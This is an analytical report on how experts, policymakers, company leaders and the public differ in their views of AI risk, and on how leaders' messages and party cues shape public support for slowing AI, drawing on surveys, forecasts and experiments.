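On a scale from −100 to +100, experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Their overall judgement was still slightly negative, at −4, against −20 for the public. Experts also rated some bad outcomes as more likely than the public did, including criminals misusing AI and AI favouring certain groups of people. The public thought AI was more likely to escape human control and to destroy humanity than experts did.

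Experts and the public differ mainly in how much risk and benefit they see in AI, and much less in how they weigh the two. Brauner and colleagues emphasise the difference in weights. In their regressions, benefits counted about three times as much as risks for experts and about twice as much for the public. But this explains very little of the difference in verdicts. The experts' formula starts at −10.1, subtracts 0.195 for each point of risk and adds 0.623 for each point of benefit. Applied to the public's average ratings, it gives −10.1 − 6.8 − 3.2, or about −20, which matches the public's actual verdict.

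The expert sample is weak. Brauner and colleagues began with their own academic contacts, added authors and speakers whose addresses they found online, and asked them all to forward the invitation. Of the 119 people in the final sample, 93 were men, 77 were based in Germany, and fewer than half called themselves an expert or a recognised authority.

### Experts expect faster progress than the public and slower progress than company leaders

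*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of what people expect AI to be able to do, and when. The panel, known as LEAP, includes computer scientists, economists and other specialists, "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions in earlier contests, and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public participants had been unusually engaged in earlier research, so even after weighting they may know more about AI than most people.

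According to Stanford HAI, the public's forecasts of AI capabilities matched the experts' in 9% of cases, and where they differed the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts' forecasts of AI's 2030 score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, were about 25 points higher than the public's. Experts also put the chance of AI proving a transformative technology by 2040 about 30 percentage points higher than the public did.

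The AI Index is inconsistent about the share of US work hours that experts expect AI to assist by 2030. Its list of highlights gives 80%, but the chapter's text gives 18%, as does Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The public expects 10%.

The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and the public gave a higher chance. Each of these famous mathematical problems has a million-dollar prize.

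Company leaders expect the fastest progress of all. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the median expert on its panel expected significantly less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies had predicted. According to Wladawsky-Berger, company leaders had forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel expected it later. Some leaders also foresaw unemployment of 10% to 20% by 2030, but the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%.

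Much of the public expects slow AI progress and lost jobs, while experts expect faster progress and modest job losses. Some company leaders expect very fast progress and severe job losses, which puts them closer to the public than to the experts on jobs, even though they and the public have nearly opposite expectations about the speed of progress.

The evidence is thinner for company leaders than for experts or policymakers. It consists of public remarks, mostly by the few executives who talk most about the future, so it can't establish what company leaders as a group believe. These executives also have reasons to exaggerate, because forecasts of very powerful AI attract investors and recruits and make the speaker sound responsible. Some of them have called for a slowdown.

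The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences among the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, and superforecasters mostly agreed with them. This suggests that experts expect faster progress than the public more because they follow AI closely than because they know how to build a model. If technical knowledge alone explained the gap, economists' forecasts should fall somewhere between those of computer scientists and the public.

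*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, lists over a million fewer deaths from diseases that are currently impossible to eradicate and a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the possible results of rapid progress. The forecasters were less sure that people would be happier. Among Pew's experts, who had similar doubts, 22% thought it very or extremely likely that AI would make humans happier and 35% thought it unlikely. Among the public, 6% thought it likely.

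### The experts who fear the worst

Pew's experts were less afraid than the public of AI's gravest outcomes, as well as more hopeful about its benefits. A sizeable minority of the experts (20%) thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the public. Another 46% of experts thought this unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. Respondents could count anything from mass unemployment to extinction as major harm, so the 20% does not measure how many experts fear loss of control.

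Films may have shaped how the public pictures that damage. Yam told Wiblin that a notable share of the people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That wouldn't make the fear mistaken, since some researchers reached the same worry by argument, but the public and researchers can give the same answer for different reasons.

Researchers have tried to quantify experts' fear of AI since the early 2010s. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of specialists, who on average gave about a one-in-three chance that machine superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Brauner and colleagues summarise this as one-third of the experts considering the development bad. That is a different claim, because the average would also be one in three if every expert gave those odds,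 in which case the whole field would be unsure and there would be no pessimistic minority.

The most quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

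The median rose to 10% when the question specified that the catastrophe would come from humans being unable to control advanced AI, yet a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be likelier than a catastrophe with any cause. The researchers weren't being careless, since different people answered each version, and naming a cause probably made the event easier to imagine. But the higher median suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and worked one out on the spot from the question's wording.

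Forecasts of dates have the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the influence of the first number a person sees) among the limits of such surveys. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked instead about when machines could take over every occupation gave a median of 2116.

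Surveys about extinction show only that many AI researchers in 2023 would not rule out a catastrophe, and that a substantial minority thought it a real possibility. The surveys don't establish whether the typical researcher put the chance at 5% or 10%, and all the answers predate the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026. Few researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named extinction as their biggest worry, which is consistent with either figure.

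### Policymakers

The evidence on policymakers is much patchier. Hatz and colleagues surveyed US local officials before and after ChatGPT appeared and found that they had become more pessimistic. By 2023, most expected AI's overall effect to be negative. Unlike technical experts, they do not appear to be much less worried than the public. Republican officials also moved towards majority support for regulating AI between the two surveys, which brought them closer to Democrats.

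Local politicians know their communities and may rise to higher office, but they don't decide how fast companies develop AI. They have direct power over matters such as planning permission for data centres. Many also felt poorly informed about AI, so their pessimism may often have been a general impression, like the public's. The surveys are three and four years old.

Security practitioners seem more alarmed. Mauro's study, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, found that over half of 111 practitioners put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above what they would accept. That answer depends on both how likely they think the catastrophe is and how much risk they would tolerate. The majority could therefore include someone who sees a 1% chance and would accept 0.1%, as well as someone who expects disaster. A random sample of 111 people would have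 a margin of error of about nine points, and this survey included only people willing to answer a think tank's questions about AI risk. The result shows that serious fear of losing control exists in the national security world, but not how common it is.

Members of Congress rarely answer surveys, so their public statements have to stand in for their opinions. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, which is what most voters worry about. Later that year Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body. Ted Cruz, another Republican senator, has argued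 that heavy regulation would hand the lead in AI to China.

Some technical experts think poorly of how Congress discusses AI. One university researcher told McClain and colleagues that in hearings "they don't understand it at all", but still thought regulation was very important. Public statements are limited evidence because politicians choose them for an audience. A senator's speech may reflect private conviction or a guess, possibly wrong, about what voters want to hear.

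### How much of the gap comes from who the experts are

Part of the gap between technical experts and the public comes from the makeup of the two groups, such as their shares of men and women. Suppose that 40% of men and 55% of women are worried about AI. In a public that is half male, 47.5% are worried. If male and female experts worried at the same rates as other men and women, 43% of a panel that is 80% male would be worried (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 55). If only 20% of the experts are actually worried, the panel's makeup accounts for 4.5 points of the 27.5-point gap, and the other 23 need another explanation.

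In Pew Research Center's surveys, 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI. Gender explains about three points of that 36-point gap. Among the public, 46% of men and 55% of women were more concerned than excited, and weighting those answers to match the experts' ratio of 74 men to 21 women lowers the public figure from 51% to 48%.

Age and ethnicity explain more of the gap. About 40% of the experts were under 30, an age group in which 39% of the public was mainly concerned. If the public had the experts' age mix, its figure would fall to about 45%. Ethnicity has a larger effect, because half of the experts were Asian and only 28% of Asian adults in the public survey were mainly concerned. With the experts' ethnic mix, the public's figure would be about 39%. If the three effects didn't overlap, they would explain about 21 points of the 36-point gap, leaving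 15 unexplained.

The adjustments almost certainly overlap, since Asian Americans are younger on average than other Americans, so the true share is probably lower. The ethnic adjustment is also the least reliable. Pew interviewed Asian members of the public mostly in English, and many Asian researchers at American universities grew up abroad, so the two groups may have little in common beyond being classed as Asian. A proper estimate would need a regression on the individual responses from both surveys.

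The gap is still wide when experts are compared with members of the public of the same gender or age group. Among women, 24% of experts and 55% of the public were mainly concerned. The shares were 11% and 46% among men, and 17% and 39% among people under 30.

Knowledge of AI could explain the remaining gap, but so could career choice, because people who dislike a technology seldom spend years studying it. Financial interest is a weaker explanation, because experts at private companies were hardly less concerned than those at universities (12% against 15%), although university researchers also depend on the field for their grants and reputations.

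### Whether elites respond differently

Two groups can hold different opinions at one moment and still react similarly to the same news. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the reactions of political elites and ordinary citizens in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), using experiments that researchers had run on both. Participants in these experiments read different versions of a scenario, and the difference between their answers is the treatment effect. Of 162 treatment effects, 19 (11.7%) differed significantly in size between elites and the public. About eight would do so by chance under the usual 5% threshold.

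In 12 rounds of American foreign policy surveys spanning 43 years, Kertzer found that many of the gaps between elite and public attitudes came from basic differences in the makeup of the two groups, not from elites' specialist knowledge.

Small samples may have hidden some real differences. If an experiment includes 200 officials and half read each version, the margin of error on the effect among officials is about 14 points. The difference between a ten-point effect among voters and a two-point effect among officials would usually not be statistically significant. Kertzer's elites were political, so the finding applies more directly to the policymakers who would write a law on AI than to the researchers who build it.

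The limited evidence on AI fits the finding fairly well. Brauner and colleagues' two formulas give almost the same result when applied to the same ratings. After ChatGPT's release, the share of local officials who expected AI's overall effect to be negative rose by 20 percentage points, while the share of US adults who were mainly concerned rose by 14. The survey questions differed and this was not a controlled experiment, but officials and the public moved in the same direction at the same time.

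If this holds more generally, a frightening AI accident would make technical experts, officials and voters all more worried, but the gap between them would stay roughly the same. It would close only if one group heard something another had missed, or trusted a different source.

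## How leaders' statements change public opinion on AI risk

The political scientist John Zaller developed the best-known account of how leaders change public opinion, in which a message's effect depends first on whether people hear it and then on whether they trust its source. He built this account on an older claim that many people's opinions aren't firm.

### Loose opinions

The older claim comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side from one round to the next, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse estimated from votes in Congress that about 90% of congressmen would have stayed on the same side.

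People's answers in the last round were as similar to those from four years earlier as to those from two years earlier. If they had been slowly changing their minds, the more recent answers would have been a closer match. Converse concluded that a "hard core" held fixed opinions and that everyone else answered more or less at random. If so, the hard core on a typical question was about 30%, because 30% plus half of the other 70% gives the observed 65%. Other political scientists have since blamed vague survey questions for part of the instability, so 30% is probably too low.

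People's loyalty to a party was far more stable than their view on any policy. Opinions on school desegregation and guaranteed jobs were moderately stable, while opinions on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing were the least stable. Questions about licensing AI developers closely resemble the housing question, while fear of losing a job to AI is more personal and probably more stable. The flat American trend since 2023 doesn't show how stable individuals' worry about AI is, because the national total can stay at about 50% while many people switch back and forth.

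### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that a message changes someone's opinion only if they receive it, meaning they notice and understand it, and then accept it. The chance of a change is the chance of receiving the message times the chance of then accepting it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at noticing which ones clash with their loyalties. Masaryk University's *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains that people resist a message only when they see the clash. People answer polls using whatever considerations come to mind, often the ones they heard most recently.

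Suppose a politician tells voters who start out opposed to slowing AI that it should be slowed. When leaders disagree, the voters' own party rejects the message, and the voters who pay the most attention know this. The numbers below are invented.

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting, leaders disagree | Share who change | Chance of accepting, leaders agree | Share who change |
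|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12% | 0.6 | 12% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.6 | 30% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.6 | 54% |

When leaders disagree, people who pay moderate attention to politics change their opinions most, because they hear enough to be persuaded but too little to know that their own side objects. When leaders agree, nobody has a partisan reason to resist, so the most attentive people change most. Attentive people tend to have more education, so agreement among leaders would open a gap in opinion between more and less educated people.

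Disagreement among leaders also divides voters by party. Supporters of the politician who sends the message have no reason to resist it, so they respond as in the "agree" columns. Among people who pay little attention, 12% of each party's voters would change their opinion. Among the most attentive, 54% of the politician's supporters and 18% of the other party's voters would change theirs, a gap of 36 points.

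When news coverage is very heavy, the least attentive people can become the easiest to influence. adambrown.info's *The nature and origins of mass opinion*, a set of notes on the book, gives presidential elections as the case where this happens. If coverage raised the chances of receiving the message to 0.8, 0.95 and 1 for the least, moderately and most attentive, about 48%, 48% and 20% of them, respectively, would change their opinions when leaders disagree. An AI accident that dominated the news for weeks could therefore change the opinions of people whom years of expert warnings had never reached.

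Zaller's example of leaders agreeing is President Nixon's 1971 announcement of wage and price controls, which Washington as a whole supported. Support for controls rose almost overnight from 37% to 82% among Republican activists, and by about ten points among the whole public. The activists were following a president of their own party, though, so their attentiveness explains only part of the difference. The Vietnam War is a better test. Zaller (2012) recalls in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that between 1964 and 1966 moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. This pattern makes sense if the moderately informed were hearing mainly the government's case and the well informed were also hearing the war's new critics. Gradual reasoning from shared values would hardly have moved the two groups in opposite directions.

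For AI, the model predicts that graduates will become the most worried group if leaders agree that it is dangerous. If leaders split along party lines, graduates will divide by party and their average may barely move. Graduates were the less worried group in about half of the countries Pew surveyed, which fits the fact that leaders have never agreed on one message about AI. The people who hear the most warnings also hear the most about growth and better medicine, and *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) extended the model to opposing messages like these. The extension makes the model more realistic but harder to disprove, because almost any relationship between education and worry can fit it unless researchers measure how many messages of each kind people heard.

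### Experiments with messages about AI

The simplest way to test the second step, acceptance, is to make sure that everyone hears the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey at a public lecture at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

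Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% afterwards. A third of the 89 raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest kept it. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers and experts had started from similar estimates, so the difference arose during the evening. This fits Zaller's model, in which newcomers have less stored knowledge to weigh against a new argument.

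The audience was very unusual, however. People chose to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their starting average was about three times the 16% average among AI researchers in 2023. The survey had no comparison group, people answered the second time just after hearing the case, and Soares and Kestin were studying their own event. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can shift interested newcomers, but it offers little evidence about people who would never attend and none about whether the change lasted.

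*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports much larger and better controlled tests. In three experiments in 2024, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 Americans and Britons to groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A comparison group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

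Reading the extinction headlines for a minute or two had a small but real effect, raising people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for critics' argument that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

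So fear of extinction from AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about other risks, at least when individuals read a few headlines. Institutions may be different, since a regulator with ten staff has to choose which risks to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, points out that the experiments don't settle how extinction warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

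Hopeful messages can also change opinion. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of 2,142 Americans about good effects of AI on the environment and others about bad ones. The positive messages lowered support for regulation.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had no party attached, so they couldn't trigger the partisan resistance in Zaller's model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment that did trigger it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 people took part in a test of how well a chatbot could change their minds about economic policy. Some first read that the chatbot was biased against their party and saw a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with either President Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.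 The warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%.

This is good evidence that people resist a source once they know it is on the other side, but the resistance was weaker than in the invented case, where acceptance among the most attentive fell by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2. A 28% cut would lower it only to about 0.43. About 39% of the most attentive (0.9 × 0.43) would then change their opinion, which is still more than in the middle group. The prediction that the middle group changes most therefore depends on very strong resistance. Resistance to a rival politician may well be that strong, since a politician is a more obvious opponent than a chatbot.

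The effect of party positions on support for a specific policy is clearer for trade. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which parties backed an imaginary trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. A similar result for AI rules would not be surprising, since most voters know few details of either. Unlike AI, though, trade has been a subject of party argument for decades.

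Polls that mention leaders are less informative than these experiments. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters for an advocacy group in May 2026. The pollsters told them that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release, and 47% strongly and 30% somewhat supported it. The pollsters didn't ask a second group about the plan without mentioning Trump, so the poll can't show how much his name affected support. They had also just asked everyone about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, which probably increased support.

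The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of American voters on statements by five well-known people. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. The investor Marc Andreessen's statement got the least agreement. The statements differed in content as well as speaker, and few people object to moral discernment. Still, the two most popular statements came from a religious leader and a Republican critic of technology companies, neither of whom is an AI expert.

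People can also hear a leader's argument and reject it. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks have said that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) presented that trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority still preferred stricter regulation.

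### Telling people what scientists think

A common idea for closing the gap between experts and the public is to tell people how many experts agree. Bullock and Courtel tested this with 1,624 Americans recruited online in *Using consensus messaging and social identity to influence perceptions about nuclear power*. Participants guessed what share of scientists, their own party or the other party supported expanding nuclear power. They then saw the actual figure, which was 65% for scientists, and guessed again before rating nuclear power on qualities such as safety and cost.

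People who saw the scientists' figure raised their estimate of scientific support by about nine points more than the others did. More conservative people raised it less. The message didn't improve attitudes to nuclear power, and in the main analysis the people who moved towards the scientists' figure became slightly less favourable. (A separate analysis linked higher estimates with more favourable attitudes, so the direction of any effect is doubtful.)

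Bullock and Courtel were surprised that people who saw their own party's figure lowered their estimates, and they describe this as similar to a backfire effect. But these people may have understood the message correctly. A Democrat who guesses that half of Democrats support nuclear power, and then learns that about 40% do, should lower the guess.

In Zaller's terms, participants received the message and accepted the fact in it, but this didn't change their opinion of the technology. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to raise or lower public concern about AI by publicising experts' views. Those views are also mixed, so a campaigner could truthfully tell the public that most experts expect AI to be good for the economy, or that most worry about too little regulation.

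### The extinction statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement came closest to agreement among AI leaders. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the prize-winning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 people two months later, 70% of US voters agreed with the statement. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a student association's 2024 survey of 273 people.

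When leaders agree, Zaller's model predicts the reverse, with attentive students at a leading university agreeing more than the average voter. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the students were younger and all at one university, whereas YouGov's sample was nationally representative. Even a random sample of 273 Harvard undergraduates would have a margin of error of about six points, and a student association's survey may attract particular kinds of student. By 2024 attentive students would also have come across critics who called the warnings speculative or convenient for technology companies, so they may have heard two sides when the voters had heard mostly one.

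At the Harvard lecture, 93% of the 89 people agreed with the same sentence before Soares began to speak, and only four of them were undergraduates. The figures of 40%, 70% and 93% reflect differences between the groups far more than any change in American opinion.

The 70% also doesn't show that the signatories persuaded anyone. The statement was new in May 2023, so there is no earlier poll to compare with. General concern about AI jumped in 2023, but ChatGPT had just come out, and Pew's surveys don't separate the effect of the warnings from ChatGPT's.

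### Worry without leaders

People might have formed their worries about AI on their own, from using it, from watching their workplaces and from what they already believed about employers. In November 2023, when neither US party had made AI a major issue, researchers including Sophie Borwein and Beatrice Magistro surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about how AI would affect prices, product quality, jobs and wages. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* sorts respondents into four types based on patterns in their answers and reports that a significant share saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers.

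*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan 2026) reports that people who saw AI as a threat favoured regulation or bans to delay job losses, while optimists favoured retraining and education. These preferences fit people's beliefs better than they would if people had answered at random, as Converse argued many survey respondents do. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 of their constituents in Canada, which found that the two groups had systematically different theories of how AI affects firms, consumers and workers. The theories should have matched better if the public had simply copied its politicians, although local politicians are hardly the leaders most people listen to.

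Zaller later accepted that leaders have less power over opinion than his 1992 book implied. In the 2012 essay, he lists opinions that politicians can't easily shape, such as hatred of taxes, and notes that many voters judge a government by how their own lives are going. He also describes leaders who respond to opinions they expect voters to form. President Kennedy privately expected to fail in Vietnam but believed that voters would throw him out if he let it fall to communism, though polls then showed no strong feeling about it. A politician who hardens their position on AI today may likewise be guessing how voters will feel after a wave of layoffs.

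Personal experience can't fully explain public worry about AI. Far more Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than fear for their own, so most of those who expect mass job losses must have got the idea from outside their own workplace. Experience probably does explain much of the worry about work, because people can reason from their employers, colleagues and pay. But nobody has lived through extinction, so researchers' warnings, films and news reports must account for most of the worry about losing control.

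### How party cues could split the issue

Voters in the two US parties still differ less over AI than over most issues. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans said "about the same" for AI regulation, far more agreement than on other issues. In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that few leaders had taken a strong stand.

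The invented figures above show how quickly a partisan gap could open. Suppose that 60% of each party's voters want AI slowed, that each party has equal numbers of low-, middle- and high-attention voters, and that Republican leaders then campaign hard against a slowdown. Among Republicans who favoured a slowdown, 12% of low-attention, 30% of middle-attention and 54% of high-attention voters would change their minds, reducing Republican support to about 41%. Among Democrats, the shares would be 12%, 25% and 18%, reducing support to 49%. The parties would then be eight points apart overall and about 22 points apart among the most attentive voters, who are more likely to vote, donate and write to Congress. Total support would fall from 60% to 45%.

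Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied why AI policy did not become polarized in its early years. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators cooperated partly because AI was not yet associated with either party, and because both sides listened to academics. Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can end such cooperation: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing area of policy the issue joins.

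Proposals to slow AI development could divide voters by party in four ways. Voters who hear that the problem is corporate power will think of one party, and those who hear that it is competition with China will think of the other. A new licensing agency would revive the argument about the size of government. If unions lead the campaign for a slowdown and technology executives lead the opposition, people will recognise the political sides. And a bill that treats AI as a civil rights matter will have different supporters and opponents from one that treats it as a weapon.

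Democrats and Republicans appear to be dividing over AI. They had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026), but by May 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less so. Zaller's 2012 essay describes a similar shift in opinion on the budget deficit. Democrats were more likely to call the deficit very important under George W. Bush, Republicans were more likely to under Barack Obama, and the best informed voters in each party changed their views most. Worry about AI may likewise be shifting to the party that doesn't hold the presidency.

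Republican voters haven't simply followed Trump on AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that his voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies. These voters may be resisting Trump, or they may be hearing mixed messages from Republican leaders, since Hawley attacks the industry and Trump has considered government testing while promoting AI.

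The source of party cues also matters. In Zaller's book, experts devise new policies and politicians pass them on, but his later essay drops that idea. On abortion, the parties offered voters a clear choice only after feminists and religious conservatives had each won influence in a party that hadn't shared their cause. Some voters who cared deeply about abortion switched parties rather than change their views. An equivalent for AI would be unions, churches or parents' groups making a slowdown a condition of their support. The extinction statement's signatories have no comparable bloc of voters to offer.

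Even if polls show a wide party gap on slowing AI, those opinions may have little effect on how people vote. Zaller cites the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that people readily adopt their party's position but give it little weight when they vote. A voter who tells a pollster that slowing AI is a mistake, because their party's leaders think so, may not vote against a candidate who supports slowing it.

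## How public support for slower AI becomes policy, or fails to

### How many people want slower AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, including a narrow majority of Republicans. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly". The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample. If Republicans made up two-fifths of the sample, their margin was about 4.6 points, so the true Republican figure could be just under half.

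Other pollsters found something similar. In January 2026, Fox News (2026) reported that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6% thought too slowly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half thought AI was moving too fast. That poll was for a group launched by Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed.

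AP-NORC also asked which party people trusted to handle AI, and 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll the same month gave Republicans a small edge. With the parties this close, someone who wants slower AI has no obvious party to vote for, and the parties have little to gain by raising the subject.

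### Rules, pauses and bans

People can think AI is moving too fast without favoring a particular remedy, and the most popular remedy, more regulation, is also the vaguest. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, while 8% thought it had done too much. But "regulate" can mean anything from child safety rules to a halt in training new models, and the question didn't mention any downsides.

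In a 2023 survey of Americans by Bullock and colleagues, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing it and banning it, as were people who trusted the government more. The link with trust is a problem for campaigners, because 63% of voters in the Fox News poll lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Many people who would like a slowdown may doubt that the government could carry one out.

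The link with trust may not hold in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no relation between trust in government and support for regulating AI among 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. But they asked only whether AI requires regulation, and trust may matter more for a proposed ban.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in December 2025 in which each respondent saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and had to pick one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because of this randomization, differences in how often people chose proposals with different features show the effect of each feature.

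Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They had to pick one of two proposals each time, so safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. The preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as large. The results were similar whether the proposals covered AI at work, in policing or in war.

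This preference is real but modest. Respondents indifferent between safety and innovation would split 50–50, and 56–44 is closer to that than to the lopsided figures in ordinary polls. Even the less popular features scored above the midpoint when people rated proposals one at a time, so respondents liked nearly any regulation. "Safety" is also an attractive word, and nobody in the experiment had to accept a more expensive product, a lost job or a two-year wait for a better medical tool.

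Support for regulating AI at all rose with education and income. Respondents who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job preferred government control over company control more strongly than other people did, but preferred safety over innovation less strongly. The weaker preference for safety probably matters more for a slowdown, since slowing AI means giving up some innovation.

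National growth seems to affect the trade-off as well. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. People in five of the countries favoured international rules over national ones, while respondents in China preferred national rules and those in the United States had no clear preference either way. This is a problem for the idea of slowing down together, the usual answer to the worry that a rival will race ahead, because China and the United States are the two countries whose agreement matters most.

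Mentioning China weakens support for slowing AI less than politicians suggest. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so they could rate every goal important. But when Swartz's pollsters made voters choose between stricter rules and staying ahead of China, a majority chose the rules.

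Public support for slower AI may be harder to sustain if slowing would hurt the economy. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll also thought it highly important for AI policy to grow the US economy. Some of the 64% must therefore want both slower AI and the growth that companies promise from faster AI. A poll that asks about each separately doesn't show which one they would give up.

### How firm the support is

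Converse found that many people answer policy questions almost at random, so the 64% could be mostly noise. The Annenberg survey can help test this because 1,241 of its respondents had answered the same questions about four months earlier, in February and March 2026.

When the same Americans were asked in two surveys whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be good or bad, their answers had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean no change in people's positions relative to one another. Their reports of how often they used AI had a correlation of 0.66, so their opinions about AI's effect on the country were about as stable as their accounts of their own AI use.

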